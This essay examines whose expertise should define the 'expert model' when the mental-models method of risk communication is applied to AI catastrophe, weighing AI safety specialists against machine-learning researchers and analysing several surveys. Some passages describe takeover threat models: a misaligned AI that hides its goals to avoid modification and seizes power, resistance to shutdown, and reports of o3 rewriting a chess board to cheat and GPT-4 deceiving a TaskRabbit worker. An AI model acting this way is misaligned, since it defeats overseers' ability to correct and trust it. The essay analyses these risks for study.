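# Whose expertise should define the expert model of AI catastrophe

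## What an expert model does in risk communication

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a possible harm so that people can decide well what to do about it. Examples include a health department's leaflet on HIV and a doctor's explanation of a vaccine. The mental-models approach is a method for deciding what such a message should contain. Its users draw a diagram, called the expert model, of how a hazard comes about and what can reduce it. They then ask members of the public to explain the same hazard in their own words, compare these explanations with the diagram, and write about the differences that matter for people's decisions. A lay belief that contradicts the expert model counts as a misconception, and a part of the model that a lay person never mentions counts as a gap.

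M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the approach with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990 and later described it in a handbook, *Risk Communication* (2002). Researchers have since applied it to flooding, vaccines, breast implants, industrial accidents and dozens of other problems. It is harder to apply to AI catastrophe because people with a serious claim to expertise put the probability anywhere from a fraction of one percent to a quarter or more, and they disagree about how it would happen. Anyone who builds the expert model from one group's beliefs is therefore partly deciding which members of the public are mistaken.

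### From diagram to message

Accounts of the method divide much the same work into four or five steps, starting with the expert model. This is usually an influence diagram, a chart that decision analysts devised to summarise uncertain choices. Nodes stand for factors, and an arrow means that the state of one node affects another. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, give the example of age and severe COVID-19, where anyone who learns a patient's age should revise their forecast of how bad the illness will be.

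*Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) recommends using a literature review and a panel of experts to decide what the diagram should contain, but practice varies. *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people exposed to diesel exhaust at the workplace* cites a flood study based on interviews with US Army engineers and a wildfire study based only on published research. According to the handbook's chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, the finished diagram need not match what any single expert has in mind, because it pools what many people know. Pooling is straightforward when experts know different things that fit together, but much harder when their views conflict.

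Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Models Interviews*, advise communicators to have the diagram largely complete before the interviews, because it determines which topics the interviewer must cover. The interviewer starts with a question that reveals as little as possible and only later asks about exposure, effects and remedies. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recall interviews from the early 1990s that began by simply asking people to talk about climate change. People brought up the ozone hole and aerosol cans and rarely mentioned energy use. A questionnaire that began with fossil fuels would have introduced the idea they were missing. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to reveal the most common beliefs.

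Two coders then independently mark in each transcript which concepts from the expert model the person covered. They can add codes for topics the experts had not considered. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom also want subject experts to read the transcripts and highlight possible misunderstandings. So members of the source group, the people whose beliefs go into the expert model, can shape the result both when they supply the diagram and when they decide which lay remarks sound wrong.

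A dozen interviews cannot show how common a belief is, so researchers use a confirmatory questionnaire to test for the same beliefs in a larger sample. The draft should then cover what people need to know and do not already know. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, say communicators break this rule remarkably often, and complain that the usual practice is to ask technical experts what people should be told. Finally, the communicators test the draft on readers. Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, compared three brochures by having people think aloud as they read, solve problems, and take a true-false test that allowed unsure answers.

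The interviews can also correct the experts. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report that experts in a Kenyan study of a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses had not known that consumers would avoid treated meat for fear of the chemicals. Researchers can then add the missing factor to the diagram and, if necessary, bring in a scientist who understands it. Lay people can add a node in this way, but it is harder for them to remove an arrow that the experts drew, because the diagram is the standard for judging lay beliefs.

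### The radon study

Radon is a colourless, odourless radioactive gas that comes from uranium in the ground and collects in the lower parts of buildings. In many countries it is the second leading cause of lung cancer after smoking, and US authorities link it to about 21,000 deaths a year. Householders can detect it with a home kit and have the problem fixed.

Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan published a study of lay beliefs about radon in 1992, which Bostrom (1994) summarises in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*. The expert diagram showed how radon affects health in a house with a crawl space. The handbook's preface credits Granger Morgan and Indira Nair with the natural science and engineering in the original project, and thanks dozens of experts for reviewing draft messages. A different pair of physicists would probably have drawn much the same diagram. *Risk Analysis and Human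 Behavior*, a later book that includes the diagram, describes it as the standard for characterising lay mental models.

The interviewer began by saying, "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." Coders matched each statement to the diagram where they could and put the rest on a separate list of non-expert propositions. Of the people interviewed, 63% said that radon causes cancer, but only 21% named lung cancer, while 29% named breast cancer. Some 58% thought that radon affects plants, 38% that it contaminates blood, and 21% that it comes from garbage.

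The answers were coded for precision and relevance as well as correctness. "Causes lung cancer" is correct and precise enough to act on, while "causes cancer" is true but vague. An effect on plants, true or not, is peripheral to a householder's decisions. The belief about garbage is wrong, and the researchers included it in their questionnaire for a larger sample to judge, alongside true statements such as that radon can be found outdoors.

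Gaps in the interviewees' knowledge mattered as much as errors. Half of them left out techniques for reducing radon even when the interviewer prompted them directly. Many also failed to mention that radon decays within days, and in over 30% of subjects this omission appeared to accompany a belief in lasting contamination. Someone who does not know about decay may think of radon as a permanent pollutant, like the chemicals at a toxic waste site, and conclude that a house with radon cannot be fixed. Explaining decay could therefore also correct the misconception. This diagnosis depends on the expert's diagram including decay, which no physicist would leave out.

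### The assumption that the experts are right

The scoping review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* states the underlying premise that the expert model is technically more accurate than the public's. This premise is easy to defend for radon. Physicists have measured how fast the gas decays, anyone can measure how much of it is in a basement, and epidemiologists have studied cancer in miners who breathed it. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), lists many value judgements and biases that enter expert assessments, but holds that knowledge of frequencies and causal mechanisms often makes experts' predictions much more reliable than uninformed ones.

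Experts can disagree even in a field where their estimates can be checked against measurements. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Burgman, Layman and French, 2021) describes an exercise in which thirteen research groups estimated how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies after the Chernobyl accident. The organisers gave them the same data on fallout, soil and diet. One group's estimate was too high for 1987 because it overestimated how much of the contaminant people ate, and too low for 1989 because it wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. The analysts could see which group had gone wrong, and trace the reason, because the caesium in people's bodies had been measured.

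Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe. None has occurred, so there is no frequency to consult, and the systems that might cause one may not exist yet. Researchers can test some links in the chain, for instance whether a present-day model pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Whether that would lead to mass death or a permanent loss of control is still a matter of judgement. Bostrom quotes Paul Thompson's complaint that treating probabilities as only expressions of a person's confidence "makes it too hard for us to be wrong". Two experts who say 0.1% and 25% may both be reporting their confidence faithfully.

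The method's track record can't replace such a check. The scoping review found over 100 papers that applied the approach, but only 12 of them designed and tested a communication. All 12 found a benefit on at least some measures, though only five reported assigning people at random. The most common measure was knowledge, and the researchers often wrote the questions themselves, using the same findings that had shaped the message. A brochure based on a wrong expert model could do well on such a test, because its readers would come to agree with the model.

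In one of the 12 studies, researchers made a video about sexually transmitted disease for young women and used clinical tests six months later as an outside check. Viewers learned no more from the video than other women did from the control materials, but the women who saw the control materials were twice as likely to be diagnosed with an infection. A leaflet on AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the clinical test, so its writers have to defend their expert model before they use it.

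### Structure and magnitude

A source group supplies the structure of the expert model, which is its set of nodes and arrows. It can also supply magnitudes, which are the probabilities of each node's states given the nodes that feed into it. Risk analysts have taken more care over magnitudes than over structure. In the procedures that Burgman and colleagues describe, people estimate a number independently, look at one another's answers and then revise their own. Model structures usually come from individual analysts, with no comparable safeguard.

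Mistakes in a model's structure can do serious harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British modellers left out the agency staff who worked in several care homes and could carry the virus between them. More than 20,000 people later died in care homes. Better estimates of the quantities already in the model would not have corrected this omission.

Experts can also agree on the structure of a model but disagree widely about the probabilities. Suppose two experts accept that an AI catastrophe requires three things: developers build a system powerful enough to cause one, the system pursues a goal they did not intend, and nobody stops it in time. To use invented numbers, one expert gives these steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, each conditional on the step before, and the other gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The overall probabilities are then 24% and 0.3%, an eightyfold difference, though both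 experts would draw the same diagram. A lay person who says that AI might be dangerous because it could pursue the wrong goal would get the same code under either expert's model.

In most mental-models studies, coders compare the concepts a person mentions, and how the person connects them, with the expert model. Disagreement among experts over probabilities therefore leaves most of the coders' labels unchanged. The labels change when a group of experts considers a pathway so improbable that they leave it out of the model. For example, the belief that people can always switch off an AI system contradicts a diagram with an arrow from the system's abilities to its operators' control, but it is consistent with a diagram that omits the arrow because the experts thought the influence too weak to include.

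Probabilities also matter when researchers score lay numbers or rankings. In 1987 experts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. Bostrom notes that in polls, the public ranked radon at or near the bottom of 25 problems. Coding people's explanations of how radon works would not have revealed this difference, because it concerned the size of the risk. *Radon Today*, a 1991 opinion piece from the Cato Institute, criticized the experts' figure because the agency relied heavily on studies of uranium miners, who had also breathed mineral irritants not found in homes. A reader persuaded by this objection could keep the whole radon diagram and change only the numbers.

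If a researcher asks people how likely AI is to cause extinction and scores their answers against an expert estimate, the scores depend on everything the groups dispute. If the researcher instead asks how AI could cause a catastrophe, only the groups' disagreements about mechanisms affect the scores.

### The decision to inform and the outcome to explain

Experts know far more about their subject than anyone else needs to hear. The diagram should include only what bears on a decision the audience faces, so communicators should identify that decision before they recruit experts. If they recruit experts with no decision in mind, the diagram will tend to show what interests the experts. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff have communicators ask the audience about its goals and options before going to the scientists. However, *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* allows that experts may help define the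 decision, since they know of remedies the public has never heard of.

Homeowners face clear decisions about radon, namely whether to test the house and whether to pay for repairs. Bostrom distinguishes such choices, over which people have considerable control, from those they make as citizens, where they have little control but can contribute to the debate. Choices about AI catastrophe are almost entirely of the second kind. A voter weighing a law that would require a licence to train the largest AI systems needs to know what the licence would change, who could halt a dangerous project, and what might still go wrong. The voter may not need to know how the training algorithm works. Someone deciding whether to work for an AI company would need a different diagram.

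The final node of the diagram, the harm itself, needs the same attention. Bostrom points out that experts who count only cancer as harm may set different priorities from those who also count ecological damage. Writers on AI refer to several outcomes that are easy to confuse. The thresholds for extinction and catastrophe below come from a 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity.

| Outcome | What counts | A case that would not count |
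|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The human population falls below 5,000 | A war that kills nine people in ten |
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of living people die within five years | A bloodless, permanent takeover by AI systems |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential | A disaster that kills a fifth of humanity, followed by full recovery |
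| Disempowerment | Humans permanently lose control over their future, with or without mass death | A pandemic, designed with AI, that kills a third of humanity and leaves the survivors in charge |

Extinction would in practice involve a catastrophe, so anyone's probability for catastrophe should be at least as high as their probability for extinction. Catastrophe and disempowerment overlap, but either can happen without the other, so an estimate of one puts no limit on the other. An expert could consistently give 1% to extinction and 20% to disempowerment. Comparing that 20% with a colleague's 1% for extinction would suggest a disagreement that may not exist. Estimates also need a rule for when AI counts as the cause, and a time frame, because a probability for this century is a poor guide to the next ten years.

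### Who could supply the model

The choice of experts can affect the expert model even in an established field. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, whose survey Bostrom cites, found that life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists did, and that university scientists saw more risk than scientists working as business consultants.

Four groups are the main candidates for defining the expert model of AI catastrophe. AI safety specialists work mainly on reducing severe risks from advanced AI. They include alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Machine-learning researchers work or publish on how AI systems are built, whether or not they study the dangers. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly in politics and economics.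 Policy specialists work on AI governance in governments, think tanks and campaigning organisations.

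## Using AI safety specialists as the source

AI safety specialists are the obvious people to ask first, because they have spent the most time studying how an AI catastrophe might happen. They also tend to give high estimates of its probability, perhaps partly because people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to join the field.

### What specialists can add to the diagram

Almost anyone could start the diagram with a company building a very capable AI system and end it with humans losing control of that system, but specialists can fill in the steps in between. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a write-up of interviews with 17 of them, describes the usual story. Someone builds a system that can carry out plans on its own, but its goals differ from its operator's. It may hide the difference so that nobody modifies it. Since power and resources help with almost any goal, it then tries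 to seize control. Each step can become a node with a possible remedy, such as testing for the wrong goals before release.

Specialists also know about obstacles to the remedies. One interviewee wanted more research on off-switches, because engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts. Someone without this background might assume that operators can always stop an AI by cutting its power.

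Some of the field's critics accept much of this structure. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) fault the evidence that current AI systems scheme against their users, but give several reasons why future systems might. Systems trained by reward often score well in ways their designers did not want. They also learn from text full of human deception, and they already set their own intermediate goals, such as downloading a software library to finish a coding task. Support from critics is better evidence for these arrows than another endorsement from inside the field.

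A literature review would miss part of what specialists know because, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, many of their ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Its interviews also revealed disagreement about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Seven people accepted the AI takeover story to some degree and two rejected it, while the rest did not clearly do either. Alex Turner, one of the two, argued that language models usually understand what people mean, so an AI takeover would more likely happen because a human ordered it. Nora Belrose put the probability of takeover at about 1% and that of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that untrustworthy AI systems in banking and law could destroy the trust those institutions depend on.

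### Estimates from the 2026 Summit and earlier surveys

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people working on risks to humanity's survival. In February 2026 it surveyed people attending that year's meeting, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

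These estimates cover disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about. A third thought extinction quite likely if humans gave up control. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The question did not mention AI, so an answer could also include other causes, such as nuclear war.

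The organisers also asked which problems deserved more or less effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeover by humans using AI, for instance to create a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, scored −0.14. Most of the opposition came from people who expected AI able to do over 90% of jobs to arrive after 2032. These scores reflect priorities for extra effort, not which takeover respondents thought more likely. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Even so, an expert model based on this group needs a pathway in which people use obedient AI to seize power.

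Rob Bensinger ran an earlier survey in May 2021 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential and unusually pessimistic safety organisation. Bensinger wrote to about 117 people and received 44 replies. Respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. Their median estimate was 20% for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

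Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report on a similar survey, which 75 safety and governance researchers answered in August 2020. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one of that survey's organisers gave its median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI as 10%.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
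| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Much worse future from too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Much worse future from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

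The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend. The gap between the two older surveys is still surprising, because the 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made its figure the higher one. MIRI staff made up 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer, compared with 2% in the other survey. Their mean answer to the question about what deployers intended was 80%. Without them and the people who named no employer, the mean was still 28%. The format may also have mattered, since the 2020 questionnaire offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%.

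### People who join because they are worried

The main objection to using AI safety specialists is a selection effect, because people join the field partly on the basis of what they already believe about the risk. Few people devote a career to preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical route into the field, in which a computing student joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the community's online forums and chooses a career reducing AI risk. A student who found the book unconvincing would probably have dropped out.

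Suppose 1,000 students hear the arguments, and 100 conclude that the probability of catastrophe is 25% while the other 900 settle on 1%. If 40 of the worried students and nine of the others go into AI safety, a survey of the field will find a median of 25%, even though the median among everyone who heard the arguments was 1%. The result would be the same whether the worried students had understood the arguments better or worse than their classmates. Selection therefore doesn't show that the specialists' estimate is too high, but it makes their agreement poor evidence that studying the subject leads people to that estimate.

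Self-selection may also affect audiences at events on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event, surveyed beforehand, gave a mean probability of 50.5% to extinction or severe disempowerment from AI. AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. The study lists self-selection as one likely cause of the difference, along with changes in the wording and answer format and more than two years of AI progress.

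It would help to know how people's estimates change after they join the field. Specialists evidently do revise their views, since 69% of respondents to the 2020 survey had lowered their probability for a scenario in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. However, the survey asked how likely each scenario was if an AI catastrophe happened, so these respondents may only have come to take other scenarios more seriously.

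Selection probably distorts a group's probability estimates more than its account of the mechanisms. Someone who joined the field out of fear can still describe accurately how a system learns to exploit a badly written reward. But worried people may also accept weak evidence for an alarming arrow in the diagram, which is one of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints. Their example is the widely repeated story that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Stronger evidence of other behavior existed even in mid-2025. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3, a later OpenAI model, tried to cheat by rewriting the board in 74% of its chess games against a powerful program. Anyone building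 the diagram should therefore ask specialists what evidence supports each arrow, and check that evidence.

### The dispute over who was invited

When the organisers published the 2026 Summit results online, a commenter objected that they had invited people who largely shared one outlook. The commenter associated it with effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that it represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers had also circulated memos in which prominent members of the same circle argued for more work on human takeover. The commenter feared that readers would then mistake a poll of these attendees for the view of the field's leaders.

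One organiser replied that some selection was fair for a meeting about existential risk, and doubted that the memos had much influence, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent and many people had probably completed the survey before reading them. This is a reasonable defence of the priorities, which the memos could have affected, but a weaker defence of the 25% median, which depends on who was invited.

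Another commenter said the organiser had missed the point, and listed five schools of thought outside the dominant one: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study social and political risks or the interaction of many AI systems, and a group around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these had been decently represented. Inviting more academics might have lowered the estimate, but inviting more people from MIRI would probably have raised it, judging by their answers in 2021.

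### Why 59 specialists are not 59 independent judges

Averaging many people's estimates helps when their errors are independent, because some guess too high and others too low. It helps much less when they have read the same books and learned from the same colleagues, since a mistake in a shared source pushes all their estimates in the same direction.

Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of judges. Suppose *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. Their average is as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 59 people, the effective number is about nine if *r* is 0.1 and about three if *r* is 0.3. Even for a thousand people, it is only slightly above three if *r* is 0.3. Nobody can calculate the true correlation among AI safety specialists without knowing the right answer,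 but there are signs that it is well above zero.

Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, surveyed 91 users of two forums popular in the field about whose judgement they relied on to predict when advanced AI would arrive. Apart from themselves, they most often named the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky were also popular, and Clarke grouped the three because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Counting someone who relies on Cotra as a separate judge counts Cotra twice, though relying on her may be sensible for someone with no time to study the question. The survey is only indirect evidence about specialists' risk estimates, because anyone could answer it and it covered timelines, not risk. Four of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* also complained that members of the field do not think enough for themselves.

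Specialists share collaborators and funders too. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics, which is more concerned with present harms such as social bias. They found that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety specialists. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article warns that people who live and work in the same few places may mistake groupthink for truth.

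Physicists also share textbooks and funders, but measurements can reveal their shared mistakes. For AI catastrophe, the specialists' lack of independence matters less for the diagram's structure than for its probabilities, because one well-informed person is enough to point out a missing node, and others can then examine the reasons for adding it.

### Checks before using this group

Anyone using specialists as the source group should publish how they recruited them. For the 2023 Summit, CEA had a committee of eight advisers choose some of the invitees, and asked about 25 other people to recommend less well-known ones. CEA said it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work, so a list of attendees is a questionable substitute for a panel of leading experts. Asking specialists how they reached their estimates is also worthwhile. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who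 you’re deferring to* recommends this for predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, and suggests that discussions of the probability of doom would benefit too.

Researchers should then look for missing schools of thought. Nobody from MIRI was available for *Big Picture AI Safety*, although several interviewees criticised the organisation. None of Bensinger's respondents gave Google DeepMind as their employer. Whether to include AI ethics researchers depends on which harm and which decision the diagram is about. A study of human extinction may not need their work on biased hiring software, but their research on who is legally responsible for an AI system could help explain whether anyone would stop a dangerous project.

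Finally, the diagram should preserve the specialists' disagreements. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but each received 70% or more from at least one respondent. "Other" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had never been written up publicly. The median respondent gave only half of the probability to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. If the diagram showed only those three, coders could classify a lay person's fear of a dictator armed with AI as a non-expert idea, even though most of the Summit respondents wanted more work on that danger.

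## Using machine-learning researchers as the source

Machine-learning researchers are less exposed to this kind of selection, because people rarely enter the field out of fear of a catastrophe. They are also numerous, and a surveyor can find them through their publications without first deciding whose opinions matter. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed them in this way since 2016.

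Machine-learning researchers also know how the systems work, and parts of an expert model depend on that knowledge. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. That ability bears directly on whether an operator could spot a wrong goal in time.

But people who build AI systems may have no special insight into their effects on society. Whether an AI catastrophe happens also depends on how companies compete, what governments do, and who gets hold of the technology. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the AI Impacts survey, concede that their respondents may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of these non-technical factors.

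The respondents' forecasts about the technology itself were also inconsistent. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

### What the surveys have found

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which suggests considerable unease. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster one. The questions differ too much to show whether researchers changed their minds, and neither result gives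 a probability of catastrophe.

The main source for probabilities is AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published figures are from 2023, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (October 2025) lists the 2024 results as coming soon. Those figures are now three years old, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points to great advances in AI's autonomy and hacking ability in the past year alone.

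In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at five major AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Nearly all respondents answered a general question in which they were to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person then received one of three more direct questions about extinction, assigned at random.

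| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
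| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The 10% median for extinction through loss of control is odd because the median for extinction from AI advances in general was 5%. Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it should be no more likely than all of them together. However, the medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% for the general question and 51% for loss of control, a gap that could be due to chance. A communicator shouldn't quote the 10% as evidence that researchers consider loss of control especially likely.

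The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Other surveys have found less concern. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019, in which 524 authors from two of the same conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%.

AI Impacts says it doesn't know which outcomes its respondents had in mind. The three direct questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Researchers who ask the public about extinction alone therefore cannot use the 5% figure as the correct answer.

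### Who answered, and who did not

The survey's response rate was 15%, so the researchers who didn't respond could have changed the result. A commenter on a forum post by AI Impacts suspected that many researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had never opened the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to participate because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

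AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Extinction first appeared on the third page of questions, and only about 15% of the people who looked at any questions left without answering. Safety specialists were probably more eager than others to take part, but there cannot have been many of them, since only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

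These replies make a very large bias unlikely, but a modest one would be enough to move the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would make up only half of the authors contacted, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%. Response rates do vary by about that much, as women replied at only 66% of the average rate. Yet even if researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply, they would still make up nearly a third of all the authors contacted. The survey is therefore much better evidence that concern is common among researchers than that their median is exactly 5%.

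About 95% of respondents answered one of the three direct questions about extinction. Only about a quarter answered the version with a 100-year limit, because the others were randomly assigned a different version. Some critics took this to mean that most respondents had skipped the questions. AI Impacts also calculated that the medians would still have been 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried.

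Others object to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI's existential risks. Grace says that such surveys have been easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents $50 each to make the sample more representative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the venues AI Impacts chose left out the main AI ethics conferences. Selecting experts by their publications avoids judging their views, but someone still has to decide which publications count.

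### The median among people who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts' strongest reply to the charge of bias is that respondents with little interest in the subject also gave a median of 5%. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and this group gave one of the two lowest answers, "very little" (they could not remember thinking about it) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). Few of them can have taken the 15-minute survey to raise the alarm.

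This largely removes the suspicion that worried activists produced the headline figure of 5%, but it also raises the question of whether the answers are expert judgements. Some of the researchers could not remember having considered the matter before, whereas the physicists behind the radon diagram had studied radon.

Machine-learning researchers' expertise arguably still carries over. Someone who trains models for a living has seen them fail in unexpected ways and may need only a few minutes to judge that a far more powerful model could be dangerous. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so further thought apparently does not dispel the worry.

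But the similarity could also mean that 5% is what people write when they think something is unlikely but cannot rule it out. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the experimenters first gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the same form. Grace answers that a person who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She adds that she knows of only one case of this effect. Running the same experiment on machine-learning researchers would show whether their technical training protects them from the effect.

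Until someone does so, the 5% is a weak basis for a probability in an expert model. Many machine-learning experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys analyze the risk carefully. Grace herself treats the figures as rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated analysis. She also argues that they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they do, even if every number is unreliable.

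### The missing mechanism

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. Van Erven told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replied that it is worth finding out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. A probability alone may be enough for that purpose.

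A probability estimate is no use to someone drawing a diagram of the expert model. If Bostrom's team had asked its physicists only how likely radon was to kill a householder, it could not have told whether a lay explanation was mistaken. Two researchers who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% may have different scenarios in mind. If one is thinking of an engineered virus and the other of a machine that escapes control, their diagrams would have little in common.

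Other questions in the survey supply parts of a diagram. AI Impacts gave 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and of authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern alone, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. Respondents could have rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be disastrous, so the ranking doesn't show which pathway they considered most probable.

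The researchers were more doubtful that AI would seek power, which is a step in the safety specialists' usual story. AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of them by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. The survey also described a warning from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for work on AI safety, that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted. Of those asked, 54% thought this was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. A diagram based on these answers would include badly specified goals, but its makers might hesitate to draw an arrow from those goals to an AI seeking power.

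A communicator could get the rest by interviewing a random sample of authors, asking each to explain step by step how AI might cause a catastrophe and what could prevent it. The sample could be far smaller than the AI Impacts survey's, since the aim would be to collect mechanisms, not to estimate a median. The communicator would need to take more care if the same researchers also helped identify lay people's misunderstandings. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers who assume this may be quick to find errors in an interview transcript.

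### What worries researchers most

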